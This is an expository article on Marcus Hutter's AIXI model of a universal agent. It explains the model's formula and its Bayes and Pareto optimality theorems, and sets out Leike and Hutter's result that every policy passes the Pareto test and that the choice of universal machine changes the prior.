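# In what sense AIXI is optimal, and how that differs from optimal performance under a time limit

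## What AIXI is and what a claim of optimality compares

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts well in a world whose rules it does not know in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built it from two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action for an agent that knows how its world responds. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, is a way to predict data from an unknown source, assuming only that the source follows some computable rule. Hutter replaced the known rules that decision theory requires with Solomonoff's predictor. The result is a definition that no computer can run. The name joins "AI" to ξ (xi), the Greek letter for the predictor.

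Hutter introduced AIXI in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He published the central optimality theorems in 2002 in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and presented the full theory in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory for students and adds two decades of later results.

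### The agent, its environment and the value of a policy

The model divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent takes one action, and the environment then returns one percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward can be 0 for every move except the last, which earns 1 if the agent wins.

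A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. "Castle as soon as the rules allow it, and until then push a pawn" is part of a policy for chess. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, including the reward, for every history. These probabilities may never change, as with a roulette wheel, or they may depend on everything that has happened so far, as with an opponent who studies the agent's habits. The model allows both, whereas much of the theory of learning from rewards assumes that the agent needs only the latest observation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considered a lifetime of about four billion cycles, with vastly more possible actions and percepts than could occur in that many cycles.

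The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the policy earns there on average. If a slot machine pays 1 on three pulls in ten, "always pull" has a value of 3 over ten cycles. The whole sum matters, not just the next reward. A chess agent that looked only one reward ahead would play very badly, and Hutter adds that rewarding it for the pieces on the board would not fix this.

A sum of rewards needs either an end or weights that shrink over time. The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, after which rewards don't count. The alternative is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle, a reward ten cycles away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Hutter gives an example in which this choice determines whether the agent ever rests. Suppose that *s* days of unpaid work entitle the agent to *s*² days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1. An agent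 that lives 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. An agent that lives forever and does not discount can always gain by working one more day before resting, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

### From a known environment to a mixture

In a known environment, the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. In Blackjack, for example, the rules and the composition of the deck fix every probability, so each policy has a single value. Hutter calls the agent that follows the optimal policy AIμ, where μ is the true environment, and he doesn't claim that this agent is new.

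Driving a car through a real city is another matter, because nobody can write down μ. A policy then has one value for each environment that might be the true one, and a policy that shines in one may fail in the next. Hutter's way out is the standard Bayesian one. Take a class of environments, give each environment ν in it a prior weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> above zero, let the weights sum to 1, and form the weighted average:

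$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu$$

This average, the mixture, is itself a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts, so the agent can treat it exactly as AIμ treats the known μ. The value of a policy π in the mixture is also the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, a fact on which the optimality proofs rest:

$$V_\xi^{\pi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, V_\nu^{\pi}$$

For example, an agent has two buttons to choose from for ten cycles. Either the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing, or the reverse. The prior assigns the first possibility a weight of ¾.

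| Policy | Value if left pays | Value if right pays | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Start left, switch if it pays nothing | 10 | 9 | 9.75 |
| Start right, switch if it pays nothing | 9 | 10 | 9.25 |

The policy in the middle row has the highest possible value in the mixture, which makes it Bayes-optimal. It learns from its first press without an added learning rule, because switching after a failure earns more reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration in AIXI the same way: the agent explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward. The Bayes-optimal policy still earns less than an agent that knows which button gives the reward, since that agent earns 10 in either case. If the weights were reversed, the policy in the bottom row would have the highest value, because the best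 first press depends on the prior.

### The formula

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a particular, enormous mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action in cycle *k* in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

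Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the lifetime, *U* is a universal Turing machine and *q* is a program for it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum supplies the probabilities. It adds up 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) for every program *q* that prints exactly the percepts in question when *U* runs it on the agent's actions, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. AIXI learns only by dropping from the sum the programs that would have printed something other than what the agent has seen.

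The square bracket contains the rewards the agent tries to maximize, from now until the end of its life. Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the bracket, in a pattern decision theorists call expectimax. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action for the resulting situation. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the highest total. AIXI carries out that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

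The alternation matters because later actions may depend on earlier percepts. In a two-cycle version of the two-button game, an agent that had to fix both presses beforehand could do no better than press left twice, for a value of 1.5. With a maximum placed after the first percept, the agent can press left, observe the result, and switch buttons if necessary. It then earns a total reward of 2 with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼, for a value of 1.75.

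### Where the weights come from

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given a description of it, so one universal machine can run every program. Once Hutter has fixed such a machine, each candidate world is a program for it, and the program's length sets the world's weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Each further bit halves the weight, which makes the rule a numerical version of Ockham's razor. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

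Many programs produce the same environment, and the shortest contributes most to its weight. The length of that program is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, so authors often give the weight of an environment ν as roughly 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>. Using a different universal machine changes *K*(ν) by at most a fixed amount, the size of an interpreter that translates from one machine to the other.

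All these programs are deterministic, but their mixture also covers random environments. A fair coin, for example, is an average over many programs, each with its own list of heads and tails. The exact class is slightly wider than "all computable environments". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives it as the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. These are environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below and that respond only to actions already taken. Their probabilities may sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing percepts.

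Such silent programs also make it impossible for any computer to run AIXI. The maxima and averages alone would only make the calculation extremely slow. With two actions and two percepts per cycle, a lifetime of 50 cycles has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible histories, but that number is finite, so for a known, computable μ the calculation would eventually finish. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) names two obstacles to computing the innermost sum: there are infinitely many candidate programs, and some of them run forever without producing output. No general method can tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the right percepts, and short programs carry the largest weights.

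### Three things to fill in

A claim that an agent is optimal needs to specify which agents it is compared with, in which environments, and by what measure of performance. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI is optimal in the "precise sense" that no other agent earns a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This compares AIXI with all policies, including those no computer could follow, and averages reward over all environments in the mixture according to their weights. It follows that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

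Changing any of the three may change which agent is optimal. Hutter, for example, considers limiting the comparison to a finite set of policies that a machine can compute quickly. The best policy in that set may still do worse than one outside it.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although a purpose-built driving system would do worse than AIXI at everything unrelated to driving. Both judgements are correct, but they concern different sets of environments. A passenger cares about performance on roads, which contributes very little to an average over all computable environments.

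The measure of performance leaves the most room for choice. It depends on the length of the agent's lifetime and the rate of discounting, and it need not use reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) redefines AIXI for a general utility function, which scores whole histories, and requires a form of continuity so that a best policy exists. Hutter also considers counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. This measure counts an early mistake that ruins the rest of the agent's life as one error, whereas a sum of rewards includes the reward lost in every later cycle.

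None of these measures includes the time that an agent spends computing. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) distinguishes the number of exchanges between agent and environment from the number of steps a machine takes to compute an action. AIXI's optimality concerns only the first. Hutter calls a model universally optimal if no program can solve or learn "significantly faster (in terms of interaction cycles)". His main claim is that AIXI is universally optimal, which he expects to be true but has not proved.

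AIXI's model of interaction leaves out computation time. Hutter describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes. The agent's machine writes an action on one tape, and the environment's machine reads it and writes a percept on the other. Each also has a private work tape. The environment's machine waits for each action, so the time the agent spends computing does not change the history or the rewards. Two policies that make the same moves therefore have equal value, even if one takes a second per move and the other takes a century. This model suits a chess game without a clock, but not a car approaching a bend, because the car reaches the bend whether or not the driver has finished thinking.

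Hutter deliberately left computing time out of AIXI. He argues that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, since a machine can search the whole game, but does not make driving a car or surviving in nature trivial, because nobody has yet stated exactly what those problems are. He meant AIXI to supply the missing statement, and left the computation needed to solve it for later. The 2000 report first addresses computation in the tenth of its twelve sections, and Hutter acknowledges in the introduction that everything before that point has "completely ignored computational aspects".

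## Hutter's claim that AIXI earns the most under its prior and is therefore Pareto optimal

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that AIXI is Bayes-optimal for its prior "by its definition", since Hutter defined it as the policy with the highest value in the mixture. This definition leaves out computing time. People who study decisions under uncertainty accept the same kind of claim about much simpler problems, though it may look empty because it follows directly from a definition.

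### Optimality by construction

Hutter compares AIXI with the standard solution to the bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", each of which pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. Pulling another arm to learn about it means giving up a pull of the arm that looks best so far. The traditional Bayesian approach is to put a prior on each unknown probability, such as a uniform one, and choose the pulls that maximize expected total reward under that prior.

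John Gittins showed that when the pulls never end and the discount factor is constant, the gambler's best policy is to compute an index for each arm and pull the arm with the largest. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) restates this result. An arm's index is the highest discounted average reward the gambler could get by pulling only that arm and choosing when to stop.

Suppose a new arm either pays 1 on every pull or never pays, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best plan for this arm is to pull it once and stop if it pays nothing. If the arm pays, the gambler collects a discounted total of 10 over a discounted time of 10. If it doesn't, the gambler collects 0 over a time of 1. The index is the average reward divided by the average time, 5/5.5, or about 0.91. The gambler should therefore try the new arm even if another arm is certain to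 pay 0.90 on every pull. If the new arm had only a one in ten chance of paying, its index would be 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and the gambler should choose the certain arm instead.

A gambler who tries the new arm and finds it dead loses 0.90 compared with pulling the safe one. Gittins's policy is still optimal for the prior, because the prior included the possibility of a dead arm. Hutter notes that the solution is "widely regarded" as optimal, although justified alternatives exist. He suggests that AIXI is optimal in the same sense, with the unknown environment replacing the unknown payout probabilities and weights based on program length replacing the uniform prior.

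Scully and Terenin (2025) point out in *The Gittins Index* that the index gives optimal solutions only for a limited range of problems. AIXI is defined much more broadly, for every computable environment.

If AIXI is optimal by construction, then theorems that compare it with AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment μ, are not evidence for its optimality. Hutter would read them as measuring how much harder it is to act without knowing μ. In the two-button game described earlier, an agent that doesn't know μ gets 0.25 less on average. Hutter proved in 2002 that the highest value in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the highest values in the separate environments, so this average loss is never negative.

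### Claim 9 and the order of intelligence

Hutter's main claim goes further than this, but he states it as an expectation. Claim 9 of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reads, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He calls a model universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task.

Hutter supports the claim partly by analogy. AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and AIμ, the agent that acts on the true probabilities, is optimal. In pure prediction, no method converges significantly faster than Solomonoff's, so he expects no agent to approach AIμ faster than AIXI. But he admits that it is hard to say what should follow for an agent that acts, and that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

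The claim was still open in 2009, when Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* cited Pareto optimality as support for it. The paper also cited a proof that a variant of AIXI is self-optimizing, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a stronger conjecture held that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour in any computable environment, but this has since proved false for some universal priors.

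Hutter also offered a definition of what it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another. Write *V*<sub>ξ</sub>(*h*) for the reward a policy can expect in the mixture from now on, given a history *h*. Policy π is at least as intelligent as policy π′ if it does at least as well after every history:

$$\pi \succeq \pi' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V_\xi^{\pi}(h) \;\ge\; V_\xi^{\pi'}(h)\ \text{ for every history } h$$

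Some of these histories contain actions that π or π′ would never have taken. In those cases, Hutter has the policy choose the actions that follow the history. This is like comparing two chess players by giving both the same positions, including ones neither would have reached. The comparison may not rank either policy above the other, since one may do better after some histories and the other after others.

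AIXI ranks highest in this order because it maximizes value in the mixture after every history. It is therefore the most intelligent agent in Hutter's sense, again by definition. Hutter firmly believes that the order ranks agents reliably, and he writes that a proof of this would prove AIXI universally optimal, but he has no such proof. A critic who doubts that this average measures intelligence can accept everything Hutter has proved and still reject the conclusion. Shane Legg and Hutter later used a similar average to define a numerical score for intelligence, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

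In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, made a more modest claim than Claim 9. They state only that AIXI earns the most on average under the universal prior, and add that it does not earn the most in every environment. This claim is certainly true, but it does not guarantee how fast AIXI learns.

The statement is interesting because the environment class is so large. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, which they say is widely but not universally accepted. Under this assumption, the class contains every world an agent could physically be in. These include worlds whose rules change over time, worlds that contain other computable minds, and worlds in which an early mistake can never be undone. Much of the theory of learning from rewards excludes this last kind by assumption.

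### Why no policy is better everywhere

The average depends on Hutter's weights, which not everyone will accept. Pareto optimality compares policies in each environment separately, so its definition does not use weights.

Some policies beat AIXI in particular environments. A program written for chess earns more in a world that consists of chess because it doesn't have to discover the rules, though it will probably do worse elsewhere. Hutter proved that no policy can match AIXI in every environment in the class and beat it in at least one. A policy that did so would be preferable to AIXI whatever the true environment was.

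The proof is by contradiction. Let π\* be the Bayes-optimal policy, which is AIXI if the environment class is Hutter's. Suppose that some policy π does at least as well as π\* in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

1. As stated earlier, a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. To see why, recall that to compute a value, one multiplies the total reward of each possible sequence of percepts by its probability and adds up the results. The mixture gives each sequence the weighted average of its probabilities in the separate environments, so the values average in the same way. This holds for both π and π\*.
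2. By assumption, no term in the average for π is smaller than the matching term for π\*, and at least one is larger. Every weight is above zero, so the larger term makes the whole average larger. The rival π therefore has a higher value in the mixture than π\*.
3. But π\* has the highest possible value in the mixture, so its value there is at least that of π.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no such rival exists. In symbols, the argument fits on one line:

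$$V_\xi^{\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi} \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi^*} = V_\xi^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; V_\xi^{\pi}$$

Without the requirement that every weight be above zero, a policy that earns the most under the prior may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose the agent in the two-button game gives zero weight to the possibility that the right button pays. "Always press left" and "start left, switch if it pays nothing" then both have a value of 10 in the mixture, and the agent may choose either. If it chooses "always press left", its policy is not Pareto optimal, because the other policy earns just as much if the left button pays, and 9 instead of 0 if the right one does.

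The proof does not use program lengths or Turing machines, and Hutter stresses that it places no conditions on the environment class. The class can contain two environments or infinitely many. The proof also works for any positive weights, even absurd ones. For example, an agent that is almost certain, for no reason, that the next button it presses will electrocute it is also Pareto optimal if it maximizes value under that prior.

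### How much a rival can gain

A rival can fail to refute Pareto optimality and still look attractive. Suppose that it earns much more than AIXI in a thousand environments and very slightly less in one. The theorem allows this, yet most people would prefer the rival. Hutter therefore proved a second result, which he calls balanced Pareto optimality. For each environment ν, let Δ<sub>ν</sub> be the value of π\* minus the value of the rival π, so that a positive Δ<sub>ν</sub> is a loss for the rival and a negative one is a gain. Then

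$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \Delta_\nu \;=\; V_\xi^{\pi^*} - V_\xi^{\pi} \;\ge\; 0$$

The equality holds because a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, as in step 1 above. The inequality holds because π\* has the highest value in the mixture. So when each loss and gain is multiplied by its environment's weight, the rival's total loss is at least as large as its total gain. If the rival does no worse than π\* in any environment, it cannot do better in any, so ordinary Pareto optimality follows as a special case.

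The result also limits the size of an individual gain. Suppose that the rival does worse than π\* in only one environment, λ. Its gain in any other environment η is then at most

$$\frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta} \times \text{its loss in } \lambda$$

With Hutter's weights, this ratio depends on how complex the two environments are. If one has a complexity of 10 bits and the other 20 bits, the simpler one has 1,024 times the weight. A rival that earns 1 point less than AIXI in the complex environment can then earn at most about a thousandth of a point more in the simple one, while a rival that earns 1 point less in the simple environment may earn up to 1,024 points more in the complex one, if that much reward is available there. The theorem therefore limits a rival's advantage over AIXI tightly in simple environments but only loosely in complex ones.

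Hutter thinks this is a good trade-off. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), where he proves similar results for prediction, he argues that most environments are completely random and uninteresting, and that doing slightly worse in each of them allows much better performance in the few that have some structure. He therefore does not regard balanced Pareto optimality as a "no free lunch" theorem, a result in which all methods do equally well on a uniform average over problems.

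Balanced Pareto optimality is stronger than Pareto optimality, but it adds nothing to the claim that AIXI is Bayes-optimal, because the inequality above is that claim with one term moved to the other side. Unlike Pareto optimality, balanced Pareto optimality depends on the prior's weights, so someone with a different prior might find that the rival's gains outweigh its losses.

### A choice among four actions

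An example shows how much these standards can differ. An agent acts for ten cycles in one of two environments, μ0 and μ1, with prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its first action determines its reward in all ten cycles. Action A, for example, gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the environment is μ0 and 0 if it is μ1.

| First action | Value in μ0 | Value in μ1 | Value in the mixture | Pareto optimal? |
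|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | No, C is better in both |

Pareto optimality eliminates only D. A alone earns the most in μ0, B alone earns the most in μ1, and switching from C to either of them means earning nothing in one of the two environments. The definition does not rank the three remaining actions.

The prior determines which action the agent takes. The Bayes-optimal agent takes A, which has the highest value in the mixture, 6. If the world is μ1, the agent earns nothing over its lifetime, although B would have earned it 10 and D would have earned it 3. The agent made no error of reasoning, and learning could not have helped, because it had no evidence before its first action and no use for evidence afterwards.

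An agent that takes C instead of A loses 6 in μ0 and gains 4 in μ1. After weighting, the loss is 3.6 and the gain is 1.6, so the gain does not outweigh the loss, as the theorem requires. If the weights were reversed, B would be the Bayes-optimal action and A would have a value of only 4.

No choice of weights makes C Bayes-optimal. One of the two environments must have a weight of at least 0.5, so A or B has a value of at least 5 in the mixture, while C always has 4. Someone might still choose C out of caution, because it has the best worst case of the four, but a Bayes-optimal agent will risk earning nothing whenever doing so gives a higher average.

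C's Pareto optimality also depends on excluding policies that use chance. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B can expect 5 in either environment, which is more than C earns in each. Hutter states his two Pareto theorems for deterministic policies, and notes that an agent can always reach the highest value without randomizing. In this example, the coin toss has a value of 5 in the mixture, less than action A's 6.

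### A necessary condition

In the 2002 paper, Hutter calls Pareto optimality "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", but he does not present it as sufficient. In the paper on prediction, he describes it as a sort of minimal demand and adds that a scheme which fails it cannot count as optimal in any reasonable sense. Action D shows why, since nobody has a reason to take D when C is available.

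Hutter points out that statisticians have a closely related idea, called admissibility. One rule for estimating an unknown quantity dominates another if its expected error is at least as small in every possible case and smaller in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. An admissible rule can still be very poor. Suppose a statistician must estimate a coin's probability of heads from 100 tosses, and always answers one half whatever they show. If the coin is fair, this answer has no error. A rule that dominated it would also need to have no error for a fair coin, so it would have to answer one half after every sequence that a fair coin can produce. A fair coin can produce any sequence, so the two rules would be the same. Always answering one half is therefore admissible, even though it means giving that answer after 100 heads in a row.

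Action B resembles this rule. Its perfect performance in one environment is enough to keep it from being dominated, however unlikely that environment is.

In statistics the test nevertheless excludes some respectable methods. The natural way to estimate the averages of three or more normally distributed quantities is to use the sample average of each. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that this is inadmissible when error is measured by total squared error, because another rule has a smaller expected error whatever the true averages are. For Hutter's class, however, the test excludes nothing. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal there.

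Conversely, under mild conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. A statistician who wants an undominated rule can therefore consider only these. Hutter thought it would be interesting to find out when the same is true of predictors based on mixtures. In the example above, it is not true of deterministic policies, because C is Pareto optimal but not Bayes-optimal for any prior. It becomes true if the agent may randomize, because C is then no longer Pareto optimal.

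### Learning from little data

None of these results shows that AIXI learns quickly. Its defenders base that claim on Solomonoff's predictor, which AIXI uses to forecast its percepts. Genewein and colleagues state that the predictor's guarantee of data efficiency also applies to AIXI, meaning that it has the lowest total prediction error and makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments.

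The reason is easiest to see when a deterministic program produces a sequence of zeros and ones. The predictor considers all programs that agree with the bits so far, and it predicts whichever next bit has more total weight among them. Each wrong prediction eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below that program's weight. If the true program is 20 bits long, its weight is about one millionth, and the total weight can halve only 20 times before reaching it. The predictor therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

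For sources with some randomness, mistakes never stop completely, because even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes them. The guarantee then concerns the difference between the two. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1. Let *L*<sup>μ</sup> be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the source μ, and *L*<sup>ξ</sup> that of Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter gives the bound

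$$0 \;\le\; L^{\xi} - L^{\mu} \;\le\; 2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L^{\mu}\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

If the source has a complexity of 100 bits and the informed predictor loses 10,000 in total, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. If the informed predictor loses a million, Solomonoff's loses at most about 17,000 more, or less than 2%. As the informed predictor's total loss grows, the maximum extra loss also grows, but it becomes a smaller share of that total.

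Hutter applies the result to a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. In each round the dealer picks one to roll according to a fixed rule, such as the digits of π. A player stakes 3 dollars on a colour and gets back 5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule earns a third of a dollar per round on average. A player who doesn't know the rule at first, and bets on the colour to which Solomonoff's predictor assigns the higher probability, will be ahead after at most about 230 rounds per bit of the rule's complexity, or about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule. Hutter attributes the large number of rounds to the noise in the dice, which makes the pattern hard to detect.

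No other predictor could do much better in general. Whatever method a predictor uses, one of the 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences differs from its prediction at every bit, so it makes ten mistakes on that sequence. By the halving argument, a predictor that gives all 1,024 sequences equal weight makes at most ten mistakes on any of them. For random sources, Hutter proved that the corresponding bound on errors is within a factor of two of the best possible.

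He also used the bounds to argue for his choice of weights. Any other weights that a short program can specify would improve the bounds by at most a constant, so a predictor with Hutter's weights never does much worse. Hutter concedes that this is "more of a bootstrap argument", because he had already used Ockham's razor to decide which environments to include.

Given these results, Hutter considers sequence prediction solved, apart from the computation. He does not say the same about action, and writes that similar bounds "can hold for no active agent".

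One of his examples, which he calls OnlyOne, is essentially a combination lock. Suppose the lock has 20 switches and each action sets all of them at once. One setting earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other million or so earn nothing. The correct setting takes about 20 bits to describe. A predictor could learn a sequence of that complexity with at most 20 mistakes, but an agent may fail about a million times before it finds the correct setting. The predictor can learn faster because it finds out the right answer even when it guesses wrong, so one mistake can eliminate half of the possibilities, while an agent that tries a wrong setting learns only that this setting is wrong.

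Hutter does not count this against AIXI, because no agent without prior knowledge of the combination could do better. But a bound that allows 2<sup>*K*</sup> failures is useless to an agent that will not live that long. He suggests that such bounds can become useful if the agent's early percepts contain the combination in some form, such as a note beside the lock. Very little about the environment then remains to be discovered, so the same bound, applied from that point on, allows only a few more failures.

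Mistakes also have longer-lasting effects for an agent than for a predictor. A wrong guess about the next bit does not change the bits that follow, so each mistake adds at most one unit of loss. In the example with four actions, the agent loses its entire lifetime's reward through a single wrong choice. The limit on the number of mistakes therefore does not limit how much reward the agent loses from them.

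There is also a gap between predicting well and acting well. Hutter proved that AIXI's forecasts converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent actually produces, but to choose the best action, the agent also needs to know what would happen if it did something else. A commuter who takes the train every day can learn to predict the train as well as Solomonoff's theory promises, but will get no data to correct a mistaken belief that the bus is slower. Hutter shows that in some environments accurate forecasts for the chosen action do guarantee accurate ones for the alternatives, but he acknowledges that there are relevant environments in which they don't.

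## The objection that every policy passes the Pareto test and that the rest depends on the prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Jan Leike and Hutter presented at the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory, shows how little Hutter's 2002 Pareto theorems establish. Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative" in the abstract. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from even the worst agent. They also prove that a stronger standard, balanced Pareto optimality, depends on the universal Turing machine that sets the weights, and that some machines make AIXI behave very badly.

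### Why every policy passes

A policy fails the Pareto test if some challenger does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that no policy fails this test. For each challenger, they build an environment in which it does worse than the original policy.

1. If the challenger earns more than the defender in some environment, the two policies must differ. There is then a first history after which they choose different actions, with rewards still to come. Suppose that the defender would press left at that point and the challenger would press right.
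2. Build an environment that returns the percepts of that history one after another and then checks the next action. If the agent presses left, it receives a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on. If it does anything else, it receives 0 forever.
3. Until the two policies part, they earn the same in this environment. Afterwards the defender earns as much as any agent could, and the challenger earns nothing.
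4. A program for this environment needs only a finite list of percepts and one action, so the environment is computable even if the defender's policy is not. It therefore belongs to the class, and the challenger does worse than the defender somewhere in the class.

Leike and Hutter call these the defender's "buddy environments". The argument holds whatever the defender does, so an agent that never moves passes the test, and so does one that tries to earn as little reward as possible.

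The 2015 proof covers deterministic policies. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends it to stochastic policies. In the extended proof, the new environment rewards an action that the defender is more likely to take than the challenger is.

In the earlier example with four actions, only D failed the Pareto test, because C received more reward in both environments. Suppose we add a third environment, μ2, which gives a reward of 10 for D and 0 for any other action. We give μ2 a weight of 0.10 and reduce the other two weights proportionally, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.54 and 0.36.

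| First action | Value in μ0 | Value in μ1 | Value in μ2 | Value in the mixture | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | Yes |

D now passes, because switching to any other action means losing 10 in μ2. It would also pass if μ2 had a weight of one in a billion, since the Pareto test doesn't use the weights. The mixture still gives the actions different values, with A's well above the rest. C still fails because a coin toss between A and B beats it, but adding a fourth environment that gives reward only for C would make it pass too.

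Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains correct, but every other policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of environments for which he designed AIXI. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the model to quantum information, still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's properties without noting this.

### Classes in which the test excludes something

The Pareto test excludes a policy only if the class lacks the environments in which the policy's rivals would do worse. The two environments of the two-button game form such a class, and "always press left" fails the test there. For that policy to pass, the class would need an environment that gives no reward for the first press and then rewards the agent for pressing the same button again.

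If the class contains a single environment, Pareto optimality simply means earning the most there. The test then excludes every policy that falls short.

But the test can also be useless for a smaller class than Hutter's. The protecting environment needs only enough memory to work through a finite list of percepts and then remember whether the agent chose the right action. Leike and Hutter note that this makes it a finite-state POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a world with finitely many states that the agent cannot see directly. Researchers who study learning from rewards routinely use this kind of model. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all such worlds, so restricting AIXI to worlds with finite memory would not make the test useful.

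### A score for intelligence

Balanced Pareto optimality does use weights, so an environment like μ2 can't make a bad policy pass unless that environment has a substantial weight. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007.

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from many fields and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula takes a policy's value in each environment and averages it with the weights of a universal prior:

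$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) \;=\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi \;=\; V_\xi^\pi$$

Leike and Hutter scale the values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle has a value of 1. Scores then lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI has the highest score for its own prior, and an agent that plans just as carefully to minimize its reward has the lowest. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one task into the other.

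The weighted gains and losses between two policies add up to the difference between their scores, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has a higher score. Bayes optimality at the start of the agent's life, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence are therefore the same property, and citing all three gives AIXI no more support than citing one.

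The value of this property depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Ockham's razor as a justification for the weights. Leike and Hutter's objection applies even if we accept the razor, because a preference for simple environments doesn't determine the weights until someone chooses the machine used to measure simplicity.

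### What a change of machine does to prediction

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose a million coin tosses are recorded as a string of bits. On an ordinary universal computer, the shortest program that prints this string is almost certainly about a million bits long, so the string's probability is about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A second computer could be built to print the string when its input is the single bit 0. If the input begins with 1, it drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This computer is also universal, because it can run every program with one extra bit in front, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half.

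This is tolerable for prediction. A program for the ordinary computer is only one bit longer on the rigged one, so the rigged computer adds at most one mistake to the bound for Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor may begin with an absurd expectation, but the first bit that contradicts that expectation removes it.

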